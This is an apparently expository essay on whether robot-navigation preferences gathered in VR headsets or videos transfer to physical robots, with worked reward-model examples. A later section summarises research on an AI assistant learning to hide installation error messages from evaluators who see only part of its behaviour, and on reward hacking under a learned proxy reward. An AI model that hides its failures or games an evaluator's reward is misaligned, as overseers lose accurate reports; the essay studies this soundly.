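On average, participants made the same choice in the headset as with the overhead video for 69.2% of pairs. Their choices matched for 68.6% of pairs between the headset and the first-person video, and for 67.0% between the two videos. Random choices would match half the time.

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the display. When a participant chose differently on the screen and in the headset, the path chosen on the screen tended to be shorter and straighter, and it sometimes brought the robot closer to the person. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because they had not controlled how the two paths in each pair differed.

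The viewpoint could explain part of this. From above, a detour looks like wasted distance, while someone standing in the scene may mostly notice whether the robot is heading towards them. But preferences given in the headset matched those from the first-person video no more often than those from the view from above, even though the headset and the first-person video both show the robot from where the person stands. This suggests that viewpoint isn't the main cause. Perhaps the first-person video hid the shape of the path, because its camera turned to follow the robot. Participants said the headset gave them a clearer understanding of the space than that video did.

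### Three reward models and the robots they produced

For each display, de Heuvel and colleagues fitted a reward model to the 775 choices, using the usual formula that links a difference in reward to the probability of a choice. The model was a small neural network. From the robot's distance readings, its commands and the positions of the goal and the person, it calculated a score between −1 and +1 for each step of a drive. The researchers then trained a policy on a mixture of two rewards:

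r = 0.2 × preference reward + 0.8 × task reward

The task reward adds points for reaching the goal and subtracts them for collisions, delay, loops and jerky driving, but has no term for comfort. A fourth policy, trained only on the task reward, was the baseline. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated drives per policy.

| | Headset | From above | First-person video | No preference training |
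|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Length of path | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Area under the path (smaller means straighter) | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |
| Duration | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Drives ending in a collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The robot trained on headset labels passed people 8 centimetres further away than the baseline, which was trained without preferences. The robot trained on labels from the overhead view passed 5 centimetres closer than the baseline, so collecting labels this way could bring a robot closer to people than using no preferences at all. The robot trained on overhead labels also drove the straightest, which fits the choices people made on that display.

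The robot trained on labels from the first-person video took the longest and most winding routes, even though people's choices on that video leaned towards shorter and straighter paths than their choices in the headset. This may be due to chance in training, because two policies trained on the same labels can turn out differently if they start from different random values. De Heuvel and colleagues report only one policy for each display. The 1,000 drives show precisely how that policy behaves, but not how a second one trained on the same labels would. If chance can add half a metre to a route, it could also produce a 13-centimetre difference in clearance.

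The preference reward might also have favoured long routes by itself. The robot receives this reward at every step, so if it is positive at most steps, a slower drive earns more in total.

### When random slips look like an effect of the display

Because nobody judged a pair twice in the same display, random slips could account for all the disagreement. Suppose that the display has no effect and that everyone has a fixed preference for each pair, but picks the other path by mistake 19% of the time. Two independent answers match if both are correct or both are slips:

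0.81² + 0.19² = 0.656 + 0.036 = 0.692

This is the 69.2% agreement between the headset and the view from above. A slip rate of 21% would give the 67.0% agreement between the two videos.

If people slip less often than this, some of their preferences must really have changed. When a preference differs between two displays, the answers match only if exactly one of them is a slip. Let a be the agreement when people repeat a judgment in the same display, and c the share of pairs on which their preference changed:

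agreement between displays = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c

The table shows how large c has to be to produce the observed 69.2%.

| Slips per answer | Agreement within one display | Pairs on which the preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 31% |
| 6% | 89% | 25% |
| 12% | 79% | 17% |
| 19% | 69% | 0% |

The two middle rows match the repeat rates in *FARPLS*, where people compared videos of a robot arm with and without extra information. The 79% for the plain interface comes from only 21 people with ten repeats each, so the true rate could plausibly be between 72% and 86%. The share of changed preferences would then be between 6% and 23%.

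Slips may have been more common in the navigation experiment. De Heuvel's participants had to remember the first path while they watched the second, whereas the robot-arm videos played side by side. The participants also had to choose even when they had no preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people comparing chatbot answers could say that two were about the same, and did so for 18% of the pairs in the main dataset.

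Slips are probably much more common on some pairs than others. People could also reach 69% agreement by guessing on about six pairs in ten and being certain about the rest. In that case the reward model would learn from a minority of clear choices, and more labels on similar paths would add little.

De Heuvel and colleagues also report that agreement varied considerably from participant to participant. But with 25 pairs each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. For the headset and the view from above, the standard deviation was 9.6 points, so those participants may hardly have differed. For the two videos it was 14.2 points, more than chance would explain, so some people's answers seem to have changed more than others'.

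Mistakes can produce the lean towards straighter paths on screens if they are more common on screens than in the headset. Equally common mistakes should favour neither kind of path, which is why the lean looks like better evidence of a real effect. For example, if people prefer the wider curve for every pair but choose wrongly 10% of the time in the headset and 25% on a screen, their answers match for 70% of pairs. For 22.5% of pairs they choose the curve in the headset and the straight path on the screen, and for 7.5% they do the reverse. Three quarters of the changes therefore go towards the straighter path, although nobody's preference has changed.

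Participants felt more confident in the headset than with either video. This might mean that they made fewer mistakes there, but confidence is a poor guide to consistency. In *FARPLS*, the group with extra information gave significantly more consistent answers but was not significantly more confident.

Repeating ten pairs per person in each display would have resolved much of this uncertainty. With 31 participants, it would have measured the repeat rate to within about 5 percentage points, if people varied as much as they did with the robot arm.

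Questions about a physical machine also need to be asked more than once. In *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, people wearing a powered ankle brace rated its comfort under a sequence of settings. When they repeated the sequence, their ratings changed in the same way from one setting to the next (up, down or not at all) only 48% of the time on one question and 46% on another, where guessing would give about a third. By contrast, *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* cites an experiment in which people adjusted such a device themselves and reliably found their preferred setting without seeing the values. People may find it easier to repeat a preference when they control the machine than when they rate settings one at a time.

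### The same path from above and from close by

A headset and a screen differ in equipment as well as viewpoint. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) varied only the viewpoint, showing 24 people the same robot paths from three positions in virtual reality. Two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other while a robot drove between them. The three viewpoints were from above, from the position of the pedestrian nearest the robot's path (0.95 metres at the closest point), and from that of the pedestrian farthest from it (2.53 metres).

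The robot followed a path from a standard planner or from a learned policy, which changed lanes earlier. In a third version, it followed the learned path but also slowed down and nodded at the viewer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how disturbing the robot was, using words such as "scary" and "creepy", and how sociable it was, using words such as "warm" and "friendly".

| Rating and version | From above | Nearest pedestrian | Farthest pedestrian |
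|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance, standard planner | 2.39 | 2.80 | 2.29 |
| Disturbance, learned policy | 2.31 | 2.51 | 1.92 |
| Disturbance, learned policy with nod | 2.07 | 2.91 | 2.47 |
| Sociability, standard planner | 3.90 | 3.15 | 3.96 |
| Sociability, learned policy | 3.99 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Sociability, learned policy with nod | 3.99 | 4.48 | 4.71 |

Averaged over the three versions, the robot was about 0.5 points more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's position than from above (p = 0.04). Sociability did not differ significantly between the two viewpoints. The difference in disturbance was 0.84 points in the version with the nod and 0.41 and 0.20 in the other two, so the version with the nod accounts for more than half of the overall difference. Because the robot in that version also slows down and nods at someone, the evidence that its path alone is more disturbing up close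 is weaker than the overall result suggests.

The viewpoint may matter more for comparisons between designs. From the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint, the nod raised sociability by almost a point, but from above it made no difference. A designer who tested the nod only from above would probably drop it. The learned policy scored 0.35 points higher than the standard planner from nearby, but only 0.09 higher from above. Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether these effects differed significantly between viewpoints.

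Such changes would affect preference labels, but finding every path equally more disturbing would not. This could be why labels given in the headset matched those from the overhead video as often as those from the first-person video, even if people found the robot more disturbing up close.

Neither de Heuvel and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues included a physical robot. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a physical robot's sound, presence and risk of collision might strengthen people's reactions, but would also make it harder to tell whether the viewpoint had caused them. That is a good reason to compare viewpoints in a headset, but it doesn't show which viewpoint produces the ratings that a person in a corridor would give. The nearest pedestrian's view seems the obvious candidate, but if the headset made a distance of 95 centimetres look like 80, the display caused some of the disturbance.

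Because of the same gap, we can't tell whether 1.33 or 1.20 metres is the better passing distance. If people want more room from a virtual robot than from a physical one, as they did with the humanoid Pepper, the robot trained on headset labels may leave more room than people need. If people are more relaxed around a virtual robot because it can't hit them, both robots may pass too close.

### Predicting impressions of a physical robot

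Researchers at Yale University tested a model trained on headset ratings against people's ratings of a physical robot. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023), 60 people in headsets followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The robot usually drove efficiently towards its destination, but sometimes it spun on the spot or went the wrong way. The simulation paused at intervals so that people could rate how competent and surprising the robot was, and how clear its intentions were.

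The researchers used nearly 3,000 of these examples to train models that predict a rating from the preceding 8 seconds of the encounter. They suggest that a robot could use these predictions as rewards.

For the physical test, they took a different robot to two indoor spaces on campus and asked passers-by to follow it. Forty-five people agreed and supplied 235 examples. The table gives F1 scores for how well the models separated poor ratings from the rest. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

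| Rating | Trained and tested in the headset | Trained in the headset, tested on the physical robot | Trained and tested on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Surprise | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Clear intentions | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The last two columns offer the fairest comparison, because both models were tested on the same physical encounters. The headset model did slightly worse on competence and intentions and equally well on surprise. But with only about five examples per person, the scores varied so much between people that a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. If the two models were really equally good, roughly 230 physical examples would have been as useful for this robot as nearly 3,000 from the headset.

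Zhang and colleagues consider the headset model's performance reasonable, but they don't report what score guessing would get, so it is hard to tell how much the model had learned. The robot's faults were also obvious. A guide robot that spins on the spot looks incompetent in any setting, whereas one path in a de Heuvel pair might only curve slightly wider than the other. None of the three questions was about comfort or safety. Any loss of accuracy in the headset model could come from the new robot, the emptier surroundings or the poorer sensor data, even if people judged the same behaviour identically in both settings.

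Later work used the same headset ratings to improve a robot's movements. When the model in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* predicts a low competence rating, it searches for a small change in movement. Online viewers rated the altered versions of poor behaviours 83% higher.

In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) then ran a simplified version on a physical robot that patrolled corridors. The model intervened when it predicted low competence, which improved the robot's driving around corners and obstacles. Its predictions also agreed closely with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). But the researchers labelled the drives themselves, from an operator's point of view, and the test scenarios involved no interaction with people. The result suggests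 that the model can recognise clumsy driving by a physical robot, but the study didn't test whether someone walking beside that robot would give the same ratings as people in the headset.

In *NaviSTAR* (2023), more than ten people supplied 5,000 choices between segments of robot motion for training. Eight participants then encountered a physical robot running different navigation methods and rated its comfort and naturalness without knowing which method it was using. Such a test can show whether people like the finished robot, but a good score could come from better navigation software as much as from accurate labels. Checking the labels would require driving both paths of a pair with the physical robot and asking people to choose again.

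## What errors in simulated judgments do to a reward model

Some errors in simulated judgments leave a trained robot's behaviour unchanged, while others make it take the wrong path. An invented example with two paths shows the difference. Path A passes a person at 1.2 metres and takes 9 seconds. Path B passes at 1.6 metres and takes 10 seconds. People score each path by this formula, with distance in metres and time in seconds:

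reward = w × distance − time

The weight w is the number of seconds people would give up for one more metre of room. Suppose w is 2 for people beside the physical robot. A then scores −6.6 and B scores −6.8, so people slightly prefer A.

A headset could distort these judgments in five ways. The table shows what each does to people's choices, ratings and limits.

| Error in the headset | Choices between two paths | Ratings | Limits |
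|---|---|---|---|
| Every score shifts by the same amount | Stay the same | Shift, but the differences stay correct | Can move |
| All differences grow or shrink in proportion | The same path wins by a different margin | Keep their order, but not their differences | Can move |
| One feature counts for more or less | Can reverse | Can change order | Can move |
| A cue is missing | Can reverse | Can change order | Can move |
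| People object at a different point | Stay the same | Stay the same | Move |

### The same shift for every path

If the headset lowers both scores by 0.7, A's score is still 0.2 higher than B's. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose A over B 55% of the time with or without the shift.

However, errors in simulated ratings can put a path on the wrong side of a limit. The factory workers' safety ratings averaged 0.7 points lower in the headset than in reality. If a company allowed only paths with a safety rating of at least 3, it would reject a path that workers rate 3.4 in reality, because the path would get 2.7 in the headset.

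Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is one such change. Another is *potential shaping*, which adds this amount to the reward for each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the robot's current situation and s′ is the next one. Φ assigns a number to every situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the robot gains roughly a point for each metre of progress and loses it if it turns back. Over a complete drive, these additions cancel out except for an amount that depends only on the starting point, so they add the same total to every path from the same start.

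Adding a constant to every *step* can change which path wins, because slower drives have more steps. With five steps per second, path A has 45 steps and path B has 50. An error of 0.1 per step adds 4.5 to A's total and 5.0 to B's. B then wins with a total of −1.8, against −2.1 for A.

This error can arise even when people's choices are perfect. If they only compare clips of equal length, adding 0.1 to the reward at each step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so their choices can't determine the constant. Comparing complete drives of different lengths can determine it, because the constant adds more to the longer drive's total.

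### A change of scale

Suppose that everything feels half as intense in the headset. The gap between A and B shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, and A's expected share of the choices falls from 55% to 52%. A robot trained only on the learned reward would still take path A. The error is more dangerous when a company sets a fixed limit on discomfort. If ratings spread only half as far from the midpoint of 3, a path that people would rate 4 in physical reality gets 3.5 in the headset, and a company that rejects everything above 3.5 would accept it.

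The scale of a learned reward also depends on how consistently people answer. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains that choices in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on the ratio between the strength of people's preferences and the randomness of their answers, so doubling both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If people pick their preferred path 73% of the time beside the robot and 82% of the time in a headset, perhaps because nothing distracts them there, the fitted reward difference between the paths grows from 1 to 1.5, even though their preferences may not have changed. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem for rewards inferred from players in competitive games, where a wrong assumption about randomness systematically biases the scale.

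The scale of a learned reward matters when engineers add it to a hand-written one. De Heuvel and colleagues added a preference reward between −1 and +1 to a task reward between −10 and +20, whose extremes came from rare events such as a collision. They chose the preference reward's weight of 0.2 by trying values until training was stable, so the weight does not measure how much people value comfort compared with speed. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds a multiple of the learned reward to the reward from the environment.

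In the two-path example, suppose the comfort part, 2 × distance, is learned from people's choices and an engineer writes the rest, −time. Path B leaves 0.4 metres more room but takes one second longer, so the robot chooses it once the weight on distance exceeds 2.5. If the headset inflates the learned part by more than 25%, the robot switches to path B, even though people's comfort rankings have not changed.

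*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could avoid this. The method also starts from a hand-written reward, but fits people's choices to the *sum* of that reward and a learned correction. If answers in the headset imply differences 50% too large, the best-fitting sum is 3 × distance − 1.5 × time. The correction supplies the extra −0.5 × time, so both parts grow together and A still wins. This only works up to a point, because the correction can only range from −1 to +1 at each step.

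Their approach also avoids counting delay twice. People who compare complete drives may already mark down a slow one, and a separate task reward then penalises the delay again. In a simulated button-pressing task, the method reached 100% success, while a reward learned first from demonstrations and then adjusted to preferences stalled at 20%. A program made most of the choices in these tests, so the results show that the method learns efficiently but don't show that it corrects errors in human judgment.

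### Too much weight on distance

Now suppose that people in the headset care more about room, so that w is 3. A scores −5.4, B scores −5.2, and the preference reverses. A reward model fitted to these choices would describe people in the headset accurately, but the physical robot would take the wrong path. Collecting more labels in the headset would only make the estimate of w = 3 more precise.

This error is easy to miss because it affects only pairs that involve a trade-off. A path that passes at 1.6 metres in 9 seconds beats A whether w is 2 or 3. If most pairs in a test involve no trade-off, headset and physical choices will agree almost perfectly even though the weight is wrong.

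No single correction can repair the ratings either, because the extra weight raises A's score by 1.2 and B's by 1.6. Limits on a trade-off also change. People would accept a delay of up to 0.8 seconds for the extra 40 centimetres in reality, and up to 1.2 seconds in the headset. A limit on distance alone could still be the same in both settings.

Misjudged distance could raise or lower the weight w. If distances look 20% shorter in a headset, the 40 centimetres between the two paths look like 32. By the formula above, people would then give up less time for the extra space, and w would fall from 2 to 1.6. But discomfort probably rises more steeply as a robot gets closer. Suppose it equals 4/distance, so a path's score is −4/distance − time. At the real distances, A scores 0.17 higher than B. Shrinking the distances turns the 4 into a 5, and B scores 0.04 higher than A. People's choices can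 therefore change even if they are no more nervous, and a designer can't tell which path they will wrongly prefer just from knowing that they misjudge distance.

A more direct way to measure the weight is to ask people what they would give up. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks how much people would pay for the better of two chatbot answers, because a plain choice does not show how much better that answer is and people find it hard to give numerical scores. For a robot, people could say how many seconds they would wait for the behavior they prefer. They would still have to answer beside the physical machine to show that the headset hasn't changed how long they would wait.

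### Cues that the headset leaves out

In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), seven participants wanted a robot's hand to stay further from hotter stoves. Another participant wanted to keep the robot out of the area where they would expect it to feel the heat. If a simulation gave no sign of a stove's temperature, people would have to judge hot and cold stoves alike, and a reward model could not learn from their judgments to treat the two differently.

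The tremor of a heavy vehicle is a similar cue. Suppose the faster drive on path A shakes the floor, which lowers A's score by another 0.5 points in reality. A then scores −7.1 and B scores −6.8, so people should choose B, but people in a headset feel no tremor and still choose A. Their label is wrong even if they weigh distance and time exactly as they would in the factory.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a system trains on the choices of people who see only part of its behaviour. It assumes that people form beliefs about the parts they can't see and choose whatever seems best on average given those beliefs. Training then rewards behaviour that looks good to them. In one example, a software assistant can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the people who read its log aren't suspicious enough of missing messages,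 the assistant learns to hide the errors.

Lang and colleagues compare a policy that looks best to an evaluator but isn't with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. They prove that the first has at least one of two faults relative to the second, assuming that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

- In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better partly because people overestimate it more. A vehicle that speeds past workers could have this fault if the people who rated it felt no tremor. Nothing in the definition requires the machine to intend to deceive.
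- In *overjustification*, the policy gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it. A robot might learn to brake early and conspicuously because people in a silent headset can't hear its motor slowing down. Someone beside the physical robot would hear the motor and see only a pointless delay.

A cue missing from the simulation does less harm if people can imagine it correctly. Experienced forklift drivers may know how it feels when a truck of that size passes and allow for that when they judge it, whereas office workers may not.

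Designers could also try to model what raters believe about the things they can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four. Training that took the beliefs into account found the best policy in three, though the researchers thought one of those successes was luck. But if two outcomes always look the same to people, their choices reveal at most an average value for the two. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests giving the reward model only what the evaluator saw in such cases. This prevents the model from linking people's choices to sensor readings they knew nothing about, but it doesn't restore the missing cue.

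Some cues are present in the headset but hard to notice. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes choices between nearly equal options from choices where the difference is hard to notice. People split almost evenly in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward. If people notice all differences equally poorly, the estimated rewards shrink in scale but keep their order. If they notice some differences more easily than others, the model can rank the options incorrectly even when most people choose correctly on every pair.

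In a version of Xing's example with robot paths, path D is the best, E is second and F is worst. E is obviously better than F because it keeps further away, but D is better than both because it brakes more smoothly, which is hard to see. People choose D over E 60% of the time, D over F 60% of the time and E over F 88% of the time. The fitted model still scores E above D, because E's large win over F raises its score more than its narrow loss to D lowers it.

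If nobody had compared E with F, D would have ranked first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that when people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the result depends on which pairs they compared. Adding many easy pairs to a headset study could therefore change how the options in the difficult pairs are ranked.

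### A limit in the wrong place

People could make the same choices and give the same ratings in simulation and in reality, yet have different limits on what they accept. A volunteer in a headset loses nothing by refusing a path, while a worker who refuses one beside a physical vehicle may hold up the line. Suppose that people accept a pass at 1.1 metres in reality but want at least 1.3 metres in the headset. A robot that has to respect the headset limit can't take path A, which passes at 1.2 metres, even though its reward model correctly scores A higher. If the limits are the other way round, the robot takes A and people object in reality.

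Choices between paths can't expose this error, because they don't show the limits of what people will accept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry score has no meaning by itself, so a system that uses it to block unsafe behaviour needs a separate calibration step. For a robot, that step means asking people for their limits.

### How far a small error can spread

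Designers will never know exactly how judgments in a headset relate to judgments in a physical room, so they need to know whether a small error about that relationship causes only a small error in the reward model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a related problem in which software infers a reward from people's demonstrations using a somewhat inaccurate model of how people act.

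For tasks with continuous actions, Hong and colleagues prove that for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there can be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They construct this worst case by distorting the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

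They also prove a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour, and c measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another. Halving the divergence halves the largest possible average error. The result requires people to respond to rewards in an orderly way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves.

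Hong and colleagues found that the error in the reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to people's behaviour. They tested this in simulated mazes and a moon-landing game, including with demonstrations from ten people who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The result suggests that even a rough correction for the headset is worth making, although preference labels may not follow the same pattern as demonstrations.

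A small error in the reward can still cause a large change in behaviour. If the learned weight in the two-path example is 2.4 instead of 2, the robot still takes path A, but at 2.6 it switches to path B and passes 40 centimetres further away. The switch is abrupt because the robot has only two paths. In an open hall it could choose one in between. If the extra time there rises with the square of the extra distance, raising the weight from 2 to 3 moves the best passing distance only from 1.36 to 1.44 metres. The same biased labels may therefore do more harm in a building with few routes.

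*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes that when software detects bias in people's answers, it should adjust how rational it assumes they are. This improved reward learning even when the detection was imperfect. It seems most promising for biases that affect only some answers. If a headset shifts every answer in the same direction, there are no unbiased answers to correct the learned reward.

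Even perfect judgments may not be enough to train a reliable reward model if the physical robot moves differently from the simulated one. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations reveal only an action's average reward across its possible outcomes. Suppose a braking robot stops nine times out of ten in simulation and slides once. A reward of 1 for stopping and −9 for sliding averages zero, but so does −1 for stopping and 9 for sliding. If the robot slides three times out of ten on a real floor, the averages become −2 and +2, so the first reward discourages braking and the second encourages it.

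Choices between complete drives avoid this ambiguity, because people see whether the robot slid. But these choices can't determine the reward for events that never happen in the simulation, such as a slide when the simulated floor has perfect grip.

### Why training can make the mismatch worse

Training searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. A behaviour can score highly because people like it or because its labels are too high, so the search can favour behaviours with the most inflated labels.

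Suppose a heavy vehicle has to drive 5 metres near a worker. In the headset simulation, the worker objects only to how long the drive takes. Beside the physical vehicle, the worker also feels the tremor, which lowers the worker's rating by 2.5 × speed² points.

| Speed | Score in the headset | Score in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | −10.0 | −10.6 |
| 0.75 m/s | −6.7 | −8.1 |
| 1.0 m/s | −5.0 | −7.5 |
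| 1.5 m/s | −3.3 | −9.0 |
| 2.0 m/s | −2.5 | −12.5 |

Up to 1 metre per second, the headset and physical scores rank the speeds in the same order. Researchers who compared the two only at those speeds would conclude that the ranking transfers. But a vehicle trained on the headset score would drive at 2 metres per second, where the headset score is highest and the physical score is lowest. If its software limited it to 1 metre per second, the missing cue would do no harm.

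*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines this kind of failure as *reward hacking*. The learned reward correlates with the true reward under an ordinary reference policy, but a policy optimised for the learned reward scores lower on the true reward than the reference policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes another case, where a reward predicts acceptable behaviour well on the training data but optimising it makes acceptable behaviour rarer. This can happen when a feature that accompanied acceptable behaviour in the data no longer does so in use.

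The remedy in *Correlated Proxies* is to penalise the new policy for reaching situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. In tests on several simulated tasks, this led to better results on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength of the penalty as

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward and r is its correlation with the true one. A correlation of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.44σ, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.87σ. For the heavy vehicle, the penalty would discourage speeds well above those that people had judged. It would also discourage any real improvement that looks unfamiliar, and only physical judgments can show what r is.

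### The case for simulated feedback

Researchers can't crash a heavy vehicle into a volunteer to collect judgments of the collision, so a reward model trained only on safe physical encounters may score dangerous behaviour unreliably. Simulation lets people judge such collisions without anyone being hurt.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical behaviour and collects labels for it before the machine acts. It selects examples that produce uncertain predictions from the reward model, receive very high or very low scores, or are unlike its earlier training examples. In a simple navigation task with programmed users instead of people, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed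 75% of the time.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated this with people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena, mostly safely, and software learned from their recordings to generate realistic video of it. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching generated clips of an agent collecting apples, and drew curves rating how good or bad each moment was. In an arena with open edges, training this way caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent collected two of the three apples on average.

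Asking people about behaviour that the reward model scores highly directly addresses reward hacking. For the heavy vehicle, the software would show people a simulated drive at 2 metres per second before any physical vehicle drove that fast, and they might object when they saw it. But if they would object only to the tremor, they would approve the drive again.

Simulated feedback is therefore most convincing when people can see the danger. A fall off an edge is as visible in a video as in a room, and recent work on household robots also concentrates on visible harm. For *LEASH* (2026), people reviewed every simulated run and decided whether it was harmful, because the researchers could not list every possible hazard for an automatic check. For *SafeCasa* (2026), two people labelled simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and the researchers kept 520 runs and excluded another 80 that needed further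 review, some because their safety was unclear. Comfort is harder to judge from a simulated run, since two paths can both avoid a collision and still feel very different to someone standing beside them.

A biased reward model may still be good enough if the bias makes the robot more careful. When the robot chooses B instead of A, people lose one second and 0.2 points. If the real weight were 3 and the headset gave 2, people would lose the same 0.2 points, but the robot would pass closer than they want. A company could reasonably prefer the slower robot, because a frightened worker might step back into another vehicle's path.

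But extra caution can cause problems that a formula for two paths leaves out. A robot that always keeps 1.6 metres from people may be unable to use a narrow corridor, and a wide curve around one person could bring it close to another. The company would also have to know in advance that its simulation biases judgments toward caution, and not every simulation does. Factory workers felt less safe beside the virtual vehicle than beside the physical one, but car-industry operators accepted a virtual robot arm more readily than a physical one, and passengers in driving simulators reported much less carsickness than passengers on the road.

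## Checking and correcting simulated judgments with a small physical sample

A company can find out which way its simulation biases people's judgments by asking some of the same people to judge the physical machine too. Physical sessions are expensive, so it might have fifty, alongside thousands of judgments made in simulation. It can use the fifty sessions to test whether those judgments hold for the physical machine and, if they don't, to correct them.

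### A test for one robot and one kind of judgment

Suppose the company wants to know whether discomfort ratings from a headset hold for a delivery robot that passes people in a corridor. A full test could extend the design of de Heuvel and colleagues with a physical robot and repeated judgments:

1. The researchers choose about eight paths, including some that trade distance against time. They drive the physical robot along each path, record its motion and replay the recording in the headset.
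2. Forty people rate every path in both settings. Half start in the headset and half in the corridor, with a few days between sessions so that they remember less.
3. In each session, people rate three of the paths a second time, without warning.
4. Before anyone arrives, the researchers fix the margin for an equivalence test and name the comparisons between paths that matter to them.

The table shows invented average ratings for the three repeated paths.

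| Path | Headset, first rating | Headset, repeat | Corridor, first rating | Corridor, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Repeats within one setting differ by up to 0.2 points, so a gap of that size between the headset and the corridor could be noise. Paths A and B are both 0.8 points less uncomfortable in the corridor, which looks like a constant offset. Path C is 1.6 points less uncomfortable there. It is the most uncomfortable path in the headset but is less uncomfortable than B in the corridor, so the preference between B and C reverses.

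To check whether the reversal is noise, the researchers subtract each person's rating of C from their rating of B. The average difference is −0.5 in the headset and +0.3 in the corridor. If a person's ratings of the same path vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and people don't otherwise differ, the 95% margin on each average is about 0.16. The headset interval is then entirely below zero and the corridor interval entirely above it. In practice people do differ, so the margins would be wider. If the corridor interval ran from −0.1 to 0.7, the researchers could say that the gap between B and C had changed, but not that it had reversed.

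Agreement between simulated and physical choices also has to be compared with how often people repeat their own choices within each setting. Suppose people repeat their choice 82% of the time in the headset and 68% in the corridor, and random slips cause all the mismatches. Their choices would then agree across the two settings 74% of the time, so only agreement clearly below 74% would show that preferences changed.

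As another check, the researchers can compare the first-session ratings of people who started in the headset with those of people who started in the corridor. If that gap is much larger than the average gap between each person's own headset and corridor ratings, people are probably adjusting their later answers to match their earlier ones.

### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Their predictions come from machine-learning systems, but the method works with predictions of any quality. A headset rating can therefore serve as a prediction of the rating that the same person would give beside the robot. The estimate of the average physical rating is

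estimate = mean of N simulated ratings + mean of (physical − simulated) over n pairs

Suppose 1,000 people give a path an average discomfort of 3.2 in the headset. Another 50 people average 3.1 in the headset and 2.5 in the corridor. Their mean difference is −0.6, so the estimate for the corridor is 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6. The 50 physical ratings alone would give 2.5. The estimate is slightly higher because those 50 people reported a little less discomfort in the headset than the other 1,000 did. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

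If the headset raises every rating by the same amount, the error cancels, because the formula adds it once and subtracts it once. What limits the precision is how much the difference varies from person to person. With P for physical and S for simulated ratings,

variance of the estimate = Var(S)/N + Var(P − S)/n

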